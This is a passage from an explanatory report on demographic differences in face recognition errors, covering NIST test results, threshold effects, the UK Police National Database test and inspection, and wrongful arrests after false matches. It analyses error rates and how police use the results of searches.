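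These ratios can't be compared with the 68-fold difference between American Indian women and white men on booking photographs. Dividing people into 50 groups instead of eight makes extreme values more likely, and pairing people of similar age raises the FMR. The regional groups also have no category for American Indians or Black Americans. The tables therefore can't show whether the largest difference on booking photographs has grown or shrunk.

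To test searches, NIST compares 858,098 portraits from application offices with a gallery of 727,975 border-crossing photographs of 349,746 people. The people come from East Asia, South Asia, West Africa and Eastern Europe, and NIST counts women and men separately. For each algorithm, it sets the threshold so that 0.2% of searches for East European women who are not in the gallery return a false positive.

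At this threshold, NIST highlights a false positive identification rate of about 40% for East Asian women, about 200 times the rate for East European women. It also notes a 19-fold difference for West African women. But in one set of results, no group's rate is more than three times that of East European women. In his 2026 talk, Grother highlighted a false positive in one of every 16 searches for East Asian women, about 31 times the rate for East European women.

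Part of these differences comes from the gallery, which has 94,115 East Asian women, 27,994 East European women and 10,675 West African women. An East Asian woman has more people to be confused with. NIST corrects for this by calculating an implied FMR:

implied FMR of a group = FPIR of the group ÷ number of its members in the gallery

With these gallery numbers, a 200-fold difference in FPIR for East Asian women becomes about a 60-fold difference in implied FMR. A 19-fold difference for West African women becomes about 50-fold, because the gallery has few of them. The formula assumes that false matches occur only between people in the same group and, like the earlier formulas for FPIR, that the algorithm compares the probe separately with everyone in the gallery.

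The implied FMR also varies greatly between algorithms. NIST gives one example in which West African women have about four times the rate of East European women, and another in which they have about 60 times. In the second example, West African women have 125 times the rate of East European men, so East European women have about twice the rate of East European men.

Newer algorithms still show large differences in false positives, and women and people born in Africa and Asia usually have the higher rates, as in 2019. Grother (2024) listed false positives across demographic groups as a problem that many developers had not solved. By December 2025, NIST reported that some developers had addressed the differences since 2019. The evidence for both statements comes from portraits and border photographs, so it only indirectly supports the same pattern on booking photographs.

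### Blurred and low-resolution probes

A picture from a surveillance camera may be blurred, or the face may cover only a few pixels. In *Impact of Blur and Resolution on Demographic Disparities in 1-to-Many Facial Identification*, Bhatta, Pangelinan and colleagues (2023) tested the effects of both problems on MORPH. They used each person's most recent photograph as the probe and older ones as the gallery, and ran the tests with three openly available networks: ArcFace, AdaFace and MagFace.

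They began with clear photographs. To make the groups comparable, they chose 2,797 people from each, with one probe and one enrolled photograph per person. Each search returned only the highest-scoring candidate, so the result was wrong if someone else scored higher than the right person.

Such errors were rare because MORPH's photographs are of high quality, so Bhatta and colleagues measured how close each group came to having them. One measure was d-prime, the separation between the score distributions of correct and incorrect candidates relative to their spread. The other was the gap between the distributions' tails, calculated as the score that 99.9% of correct candidates exceed minus the score that only 0.1% of incorrect candidates exceed. A negative gap means that the tails overlap.

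| Group | d-prime in verification, ArcFace | d-prime in searches, ArcFace | Tail gap, ArcFace | Tail gap, AdaFace | Tail gap, MagFace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| African American men | 9.94 | 9.55 | 0.060 | 0.048 | 0.029 |
| White men | 9.21 | 8.43 | 0.059 | 0.021 | −0.048 |
| White women | 8.35 | 6.84 | 0.018 | −0.068 | −0.123 |
| African American women | 8.40 | 6.82 | −0.044 | −0.058 | −0.083 |

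(The verification column uses all the photographs in their version of MORPH, and the others use the balanced sets.)

These searches are at least as accurate for African American men as for white men, although African American men have a higher false match rate in verification. This is because a search for the top candidate uses no threshold, so if all of a group's scores are a little higher, the order of the candidates stays the same. A demographic difference measured at a fixed threshold may therefore disappear when the system returns the best match.

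The difference between women and men is consistent across the networks, but the order of the two groups of women varies. African American women have the worse tail gap with ArcFace and the better one with AdaFace and MagFace. Bhatta and colleagues describe the order of the groups as the same in the balanced and unbalanced sets, but it differs in their figures for AdaFace and MagFace. The tail gaps are imprecise because 0.1% of 2,797 searches is about three.

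The researchers then degraded the probes and left the gallery photographs unchanged. They blurred the probes in five steps and, separately, shrank them from 224 by 224 pixels to as little as 28 by 28. At the strongest blur, ArcFace ranked the wrong person first in more than 1% of searches for both African American and white women. At 28 by 28 pixels, the figure for women was above 10%. The gap between women and men was much larger than the gap between African American and white people.

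Bhatta and colleagues call these errors false positive identifications. But everyone they searched for was in the gallery, so NIST would count these errors as missed matches, measured by FNIR(N, 1, 0), the share of searches in which the right person does not come first. The scores also fit this description, since blur and low resolution lowered the scores of the right people and hardly changed those of the wrong ones. If the system had used a threshold, many of these searches would probably have returned nobody instead of the wrong person.

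Other algorithms may react differently. Grother gives the example of a tiny face getting a high similarity score when compared with a different person. He warns against giving a network images far outside the conditions it was designed for.

The experiment on MORPH probably understates the difficulty of real surveillance images. The faces were still frontal and evenly lit, and the researchers had already located and aligned them. In practice, software may not find a face this small. MORPH also has only about 26,400 people, and a police gallery of millions would contain many more lookalikes. Still, the results show that a low error rate on clear mugshots does not predict the error rate on small or blurred faces, and that estimating blur and resolution before a search would be worthwhile.

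### Profile photographs and uncontrolled images

Algorithms have become better at recognizing turned faces. ROC (2024), formerly Rank One Computing, reported that several algorithms rank the right person first about 95% of the time when comparing frontal and profile mugshots in a database of 1.6 million. That is about 50 errors per 1,000 searches, compared with roughly one per 1,000 for the best algorithms on good frontal portraits. ROC calls profile mugshots a constrained task and wants NIST to add an existing set of video images to its regular tests.

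Grother's searches for his own face show similar progress. In 2023 the most extreme head turn in a successful search was 60 degrees, and in 2026 it was a full profile. But with another photograph in 2026, only one algorithm, a Chinese one, placed him among the top 50 candidates, at rank 15.

There is much less evidence on how poor images affect demographic differences. Canmetin and others have criticised NIST for testing on images that are "overly ideal compared to real world conditions". NIST replies much as Grother and colleagues did to similar critics in 2019. It adds that poor image quality may increase or reduce the differences in false positives, depending on the algorithm, and that researchers do not yet fully understand when each happens.

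The ratio between two groups' error rates on booking photographs is therefore not a reliable estimate of the ratio on street-camera images. A tenfold difference could shrink or grow, even if the groups stay in the same order.

### Thresholds set on booking photographs

In 2019, Grother and colleagues tested whether a threshold set on one kind of photograph also works for another. For each algorithm, they used about 93 million comparisons of different people's mugshots to find the threshold that gave an FMR of three in 100,000. They then applied it to 195 billion comparisons of portraits from immigration applications.

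Three algorithms, SIAT-004, PSL-001 and Sensetime-002, had high false match rates on the portraits across all the countries of birth. Chance can't explain this, because the mugshot comparisons used to set each threshold included about 2,800 false matches. Bad photography can't explain it either, because both sets consist of well-lit portraits.

The likely reason is that NIST gives an algorithm the image type before it processes the image. The software can then treat mugshots and application portraits differently, which may shift the scores. Grother and colleagues conclude that thresholds "are not portable" for such algorithms. An operator who didn't know this could buy a system with excellent results on mugshots, use it on identity portraits, and get far more false matches than expected.

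Many algorithms stayed close to the intended false match rate (FMR), at least for men from Eastern Europe. For these algorithms, changing the type of image affected the FMR less than changing the people photographed. With Imperial-002, the threshold set on mugshots gave an FMR of 0.000046 for Polish people, about 1.5 times the intended rate, and 0.0024 for Vietnamese people, 80 times the intended rate. Both figures are for pairs of the same sex but any age.

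A change in the gallery can also make an old threshold unsuitable. NIST gives a hypothetical example of a gallery with 20,000 women and 80,000 men. Photographs of two different women falsely match once in 100,000 comparisons, those of two different men once in 10 million, and women never match men. A search for a woman who is not in the gallery returns a false positive about 18% of the time, compared with 0.8% for a man.

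Now suppose the numbers are reversed, with 80,000 women and 20,000 men. With the same algorithm and threshold, the women's rate rises to about 55% and the men's falls to 0.2%. A police force that borrows a threshold from another force would therefore need to check that the two galleries are similar in size, mix of people and type of photograph.

NIST warns that thresholds depend on the developer, the algorithm and often the version, so an operator who installs a more accurate version but keeps the old threshold may get very different error rates.

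### What a buyer should measure

Grother and colleagues advise users to test their own algorithm on their own images. For a police force, this means measuring false positives and false negatives on its own probe and gallery images, separately for each demographic group and at the threshold it plans to use. A test on mugshots is enough only if the force will search with mugshots.

To measure false positives, a police force needs to search for people who are not in the gallery. It can set up these searches by temporarily removing some people's photographs from the gallery. NIST recommends running such searches in bulk, outside normal operations, because ordinary use may not provide enough.

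A force needs many searches to measure a group's false positive identification rate (FPIR). If the true rate is 0.2%, 50,000 searches produce about 100 false positives, enough to measure the rate to within roughly 10% of its true value. With 500 searches, the force would expect only one false positive and could easily see none, so it might conclude that the system makes no false positives for that group. For small groups, a force may have to rely partly on outside tests.

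NIST advises setting the threshold based on the demographic group with the highest false positive identification rate (FPIR). This causes more missed matches, but the increase is smaller with an accurate algorithm, which is another reason to replace old software. A threshold has no effect when a police force's system always returns a fixed number of candidates.

An international standard, ISO/IEC 19795-10:2024, now covers the reporting of demographic differences. According to NIST, it requires two summary measures. One divides the highest error rate by the geometric mean of all the groups' rates:

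highest rate ÷ (rate₁ × rate₂ × … × rateₙ)^(1/n)

The other is the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. It is based on the average difference between groups' error rates, relative to their mean, and runs from 0 to 1. Lower values of either measure mean more equal rates.

Unlike a simple ratio of worst to best, the standard's measure also reflects the error rates of the groups in between. Suppose that four groups have 1, 1, 1 and 100 false matches per million comparisons with one algorithm, and 1, 10, 10 and 100 with another. The ratio of worst to best is 100 for both. The geometric means are about 3.2 and 10, so the standard's measure, which divides the worst rate by the geometric mean, is about 32 for the first algorithm and 10 for the second. It is higher for the first because one group's false match rate is far above all the others.

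Neither measure changes if every group's error rate becomes ten times higher, so a system can score well and still make far too many errors. The first measure also can't be calculated if any group has no recorded errors, because the geometric mean is then zero, and this is quite likely in a small test. Buyers therefore need the groups' actual error rates and the number of comparisons used to calculate them.

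A summary measure of inequality doesn't show how much is acceptable either. Grother and colleagues wrote in 2019 that nobody had formally specified how large a demographic difference is tolerable for any use of biometrics. They suggested that the limit should depend on the consequences of an error, which are much more serious in a criminal investigation than in controlling entry to an office.

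## What happens when police search a database of booking photographs

When police search for an unknown suspect, a false match harms someone in the gallery who looks similar, rather than the person in the probe image. The wrongly matched person may have to answer for a crime they know nothing about. The risk depends on the algorithm, whose photographs the police hold, and whom they search for.

### How the gallery and the algorithm combine

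If an algorithm compares the suspect's image (the probe) separately with each person in the booking photograph database (the gallery), the expected number of false matches from each demographic group is the number of its members in the gallery multiplied by the rate at which they falsely match people in the suspect's group. The expected total is the sum across groups.

In an invented example, a city has 900,000 residents from group A and 100,000 from group B. Police hold booking photographs of 70,000 people from A and 30,000 from B, so group B makes up 10% of the city but 30% of the database. At the match threshold the police use, comparing two different people from A produces a false match once in 10 million comparisons. The rate is five in 10 million for two people from B, and one in 100 million for a person from A and a person from B.

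The table gives the expected number of false matches per 1,000 searches for suspects who are not in the gallery. It also gives the number expected if the gallery had the same mix of groups as the city, or if both groups had group A's false match rate.

| Gallery | False match rate within group B | Suspect from A | Suspect from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same mix as the city | Same as group A | 9.1 | 1.9 |
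| Same mix as the city | Five times as high | 9.1 | 5.9 |
| Police gallery | Same as group A | 7.3 | 3.7 |
| Police gallery | Five times as high | 7.3 | 15.7 |

In the police gallery, searches for suspects from group B return about twice as many false matches as searches for suspects from group A. In a gallery with the city's demographic mix, they return fewer, even though group B's false match rate is five times as high.

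To calculate the risk to people in the gallery, suppose police make 100,000 searches, 80,000 for suspects from A and 20,000 for suspects from B. An enrolled person from A can expect 0.0082 false matches, and one from B 0.0108, or 1.3 times as many. Residents from B are also almost four times as likely to be in the gallery, so the average resident from B has about five times the risk of the average resident from A. Removing either the over-representation or the fivefold difference in FMR would reduce that ratio to 1.3.

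As NIST warns, these sums don't hold for search algorithms that adjust their scores to the rest of the gallery.

### When the software always returns a list

When police search without a threshold, only the person who reviews the candidates can prevent a false match. According to POST, the UK Parliament's research office for science and technology, British searches with CCTV stills and similar images produce a list of the most similar faces, which an operator then checks.

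The share of accepted matches that are wrong depends heavily on how often the suspect is in the gallery. Suppose the suspect is there in 500 of 1,000 searches and the software ranks that person first 99% of the time. A reviewer who looks only at the first candidate and accepts 95% of the correct ones will accept about 470. In the other 500 searches, the first candidate is a lookalike. If the reviewer accepts 10% of these, that adds 50 errors, so about one accepted match in ten is wrong. If the suspect is in the gallery in only 200 of the searches, the share rises to 30%, even with the same software and reviewer accuracy.

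The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* points out that human reviewers may be unable to correct the software's errors, because the software is often more accurate than people and its errors occur on difficult cases. A larger database makes their job harder because it is likely to contain closer lookalikes.

A witness's choice of the candidate from a photo line-up is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the search selected that person for resembling the suspect. Evidence unrelated to the face, such as where the candidate was at the time of the crime, is a much better check.

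### A test of Britain's national system

The UK has published unusually detailed evidence about a working police system. UK police can search about 19 million custody images through the Police National Database (PND) and make around 25,000 face searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of a test it commissioned. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes the test. The software tested was version 5.5 of Cognitec's FaceVACS-DBScan ID, which dates from 2020. Cognitec has since reached version 5.9, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*.

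The testers used photographs of 401 volunteers from acting agencies and the police cadets. Some were custody-style portraits, and others were selfies or pictures taken indoors and outdoors with phones and cameras. The gallery consisted almost entirely of real custody images from London's Metropolitan Police, about 180,000 in all. It had roughly 30,000 images each of Asian, Black and white women and men. ("Asian" here includes people of Indian, Pakistani and Bangladeshi origin.)

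In 3,513 searches the volunteer was in the gallery, and without a threshold the software ranked the right person first in all but three. In another 3,914 searches the volunteer was not in the gallery. The table shows how often those searches returned a false positive at four thresholds.

| Group | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 1.2% | 9.9% | 38.5% | 71.6% |
| Black men | 0.0% | 0.4% | 6.2% | 26.8% |
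| Asian women | 0.0% | 3.0% | 20.9% | 48.0% |
| Asian men | 0.4% | 5.3% | 15.8% | 38.6% |
| White women | 0.0% | 0.1% | 3.2% | 14.9% |
| White men | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.6% | 8.4% |

At 0.80, with women and men combined, the rates were 5.5% for Black people, 4.0% for Asian people and 0.04% for white people. The gallery had about the same number of images from each group, so its composition can't explain these differences.

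The exact ratios are much less certain. The 9.9% comes from 60 Black women and has a standard error of 2.6 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be between 5% and 15%. The 0.04% for white people probably represents a single false positive. At 0.75, where there are more errors, the rate for Black people is about ten times the rate for white people (23.7% and 2.4%).

The Home Office does not directly state the threshold police use, but it says that at the operational setting the software returns the right person in over 99% of searches for people in the gallery. In the test, that corresponds to a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, since the figure was 99.0% at 0.80 and 97.4% at 0.85. The test found large demographic differences at 0.80 and at both lower thresholds, although the Home Office says the bias occurs "in a limited set of circumstances".

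Real searches are also harder than the test. The volunteers' photographs were sharp, with about 200 pixels between the eyes, and the PND has more than 100 times as many images as the test gallery. If false matches grew in proportion to the number of images, the overall false positive rate of 2.7% at 0.80 would become almost three false candidates per search. This estimate is rough, because the PND has a different mix of people and the algorithm may not treat every comparison separately.

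### Whom police search for

The National Physical Laboratory also calculated who would come up as a false match if the suspects had the same mix of sex and ethnicity as people who are arrested. The next table covers searches for people not in the gallery and counts only the first candidate. Its first column comes from the arrest numbers the laboratory used.

| Group | Share of suspects | Share of false first candidates, no threshold | Share of false first candidates, threshold 0.70 |
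|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 69% | 47% | 29% |
| White women | 13% | 16% | 14% |
| Black men | 9% | 10% | 16% |
| Asian men | 7% | 19% | 27% |
| Black women | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| Asian women | 1% | 4% | 4% |

The threshold makes the demographic distribution much less like that of the suspects, because it removes most weak false matches between white men but leaves many between Asian men or Black women. It still protects everyone to some extent, since only 13% of these searches return anybody.

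These shares would be different in the PND. White men made up a sixth of the test gallery, but they are probably a much larger part of a national collection of arrest photographs. More of the false matches would then be of white men, just because the database holds more photographs of them.

Police decisions influence the mix of suspects too. South Wales Police officers can photograph someone with a smartphone and search custody images on the spot. According to Bot Mutiny's *South Wales Police Face Scans Selected Ethnic Minority People at 24%* (2026), ethnic minorities were 24% of the people officers selected for these scans in 2025, compared with 11% of those arrested and about 7% of the local population. The gap is large, though there were only 271 scans. In this kind of search, the person in the probe image is standing in front of an officer and can be harmed by a false match.

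### The original threshold and the new algorithm

Police leaders learned of the bias in September 2024, according to the online magazine DESIblitz, more than a year before the Home Office published the results. They introduced a stricter threshold that reduced the bias, then returned to the original one. Forces had complained that the change gave them fewer potential suspects, as Wilding and Boffey reported in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*.

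In the laboratory's test, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.85 cut the false positive rate for Black women from 9.9% to 1.2%, but it also reduced the share of enrolled volunteers the software found from 99.0% to 97.4%. This drop would be larger with poor CCTV images, because blur lowers the scores of correct matches, so the forces' complaint is credible. But a stricter threshold also removes people who had nothing to do with the crime, so having fewer potential suspects is not necessarily a loss.

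The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, had not known about the bias. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), a deputy commissioner called it disappointing that nobody had told the regulator earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and police. Two police and crime commissioners, speaking for their association, the APCC, concluded that police had deployed the technology without adequate safeguards.

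The Home Office responded by buying another algorithm, which it says police can use at settings with "no significant demographic variation in performance". It planned to test the algorithm in operation in early 2026. It also reissued guidance to users and asked the police inspectorate to investigate.

The assurance about the new algorithm is weaker than it may sound. In the laboratory's test of the old algorithm at a threshold of 0.85, the differences between groups were not statistically significant either, even though Black women had a false positive rate of 1.2% and white people had no false positives. A test with 60 Black women can easily miss a difference that would matter over 25,000 searches a month in a far larger gallery. The inspectors still reported bias in November 2026, so the purchase had evidently not solved the problem when they carried out their inspection.

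### What the inspectors found

His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary and Fire & Rescue Services (HMICFRS) published its report on these searches in November 2026. Police made 291,341 of them in the year to March 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match, according to *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by CaraComp, which sells face comparison software. The 74% doesn't show how many of the possible matches were correct.

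Some of the problems came from the probe images. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), a summary of Guardian coverage, says users had uploaded images that were blurred or showed several faces, which made a reliable match less likely. A better algorithm would help only to a point, because it can't recover facial detail the camera didn't record, and someone still has to choose which of several faces to search for.

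Other problems came mostly from how police used the results. Some investigators did not know that a search result is intelligence and not evidence, or did not look for enough corroboration before acting on it. In a small number of cases, officers relied on the results so heavily that they took inappropriate action. The Home Office had cited review by a trained operator and then by an investigator as its main protection against bias, but the inspectors' findings show that investigators did not always provide it.

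Inspectors also found that forces had kept custody images they should have deleted, which is an old problem. Computer Weekly reports that Fraser Sampson, then the biometrics commissioner for England and Wales, estimated in 2023 that police probably held several million images unlawfully. If police held three million of the 19 million images unlawfully, and the people in those images were typical of the gallery, about one false match in six would fall on someone who should not have been in it. Wilding and Milmo found in *Hundreds of thousands of innocent people on police databases* that even the lawful part of the collection includes many people whom police never charged.

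The data protection regulator reached similar conclusions in its audits. Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts* reports that police followed the rules less well in these searches than in live face recognition, and that they needed to keep better records of where images came from and how police used them.

### Wrongful arrests

By March 2026, the Federation of American Scientists had counted at least nine wrongful arrests in the United States that followed a false match. Most of the people arrested were Black. The true number of such arrests is probably higher, because someone under arrest may never find out that police used face recognition.

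Only some of the nine cases involved booking photographs. Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking after a search returned her mugshot from an earlier arrest. Police arrested Christopher Gatlin for a violent assault after a search that covered mugshots from the St. Louis area. But the search that led Detroit police to wrongly arrest Robert Williams for theft returned an old driving licence photograph. People with no arrest record can therefore also be misidentified if police search other collections.

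Algorithm error does not fully explain these arrests. Gatlin's case began with a grainy picture of a hooded, partly covered face, which nobody could have expected to give a reliable match. Police then arrested him without corroborating evidence, and he spent 17 months in jail. Woodruff was eight months pregnant and surveillance footage showed that the suspect was not, so a simple check could have prevented her 11 hours in detention. A white grandmother in Tennessee spent nearly six months in jail over a bank fraud in North Dakota, a state she had never visited.

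If the offender's photograph is not in the database, a system that returns the most similar person is working as designed. The mistake is made when police treat that person as the offender. *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* (McConvey, 2026) reports that police there made wrongful arrests after treating search results as probable cause, the legal standard for an arrest, instead of as leads to investigate.

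Unequal false match rates could still help explain why most of the nine were Black, as could the large share of Black people in mugshot galleries, the choice of cases in which police run a search, and the way officers treat the people whose photographs it returns. Nine cases are far too few to separate the effects of these factors.

Britain has had at least one such case. In December 2025, Tom Quinn reported, the commissioners said no individual harm had come to light, "more by luck than design". The next month, police wrongly arrested an Asian man in a case involving one of these searches, according to the criminal justice writer Russell Webster.

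### The dispute over police use

Police say these searches help solve crimes. The New York Police Department says face recognition led to 2,878 arrests in its first five years of use, the Federation of American Scientists reports. Sarah Jones, the UK policing minister, has called the technology the biggest breakthrough since DNA matching, according to the AI Incident Database. In 2025, before its critical report, HMICFRS urged forces to "fully exploit" searches of stored images and never to close an investigation without checking available images against the PND and other databases, according to Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT*.

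The arrest figures are good evidence that face recognition often produces useful leads. They don't show how many of the arrests led to a conviction, or how many offenders police would have found anyway. Dividing the nine known wrongful arrests by figures like these wouldn't give an error rate, because there is no complete count of either the mistakes or the searches.

Some critics want to stop the searches altogether. Writing for EFF, Guariglia (2025) argues in *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms* that police use is too dangerous even if the software is accurate. He cites a Washington Post investigation in which officers called the results mere leads but routinely arrested the most likely match without investigating first. This is a strong objection to relying on written rules about human review, but a weaker argument that no rules could work.

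British critics focus on oversight. According to Bot Mutiny, Jasleen Chaggar of the campaign group Big Brother Watch says police don't log these searches, so people could become suspects without knowing why. The inspectors also found that no comprehensive law governs the technology. A week before their report, the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) promised new safeguards and an independent watchdog.

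Better records would also show whether the searches are worth making. Police Scotland made 3,813 face searches of the PND in 2023–24, according to the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search*. Biometric Update's *Poor quality images hold Scottish police facial recognition matches to 2%* reports that only 2% returned a potential match, far below the 74% reported for the UK. The two figures probably count different things, such as matches before and after an operator checks them. Computer Weekly reports that the Scottish review had no data on false positives or what happened after a match.
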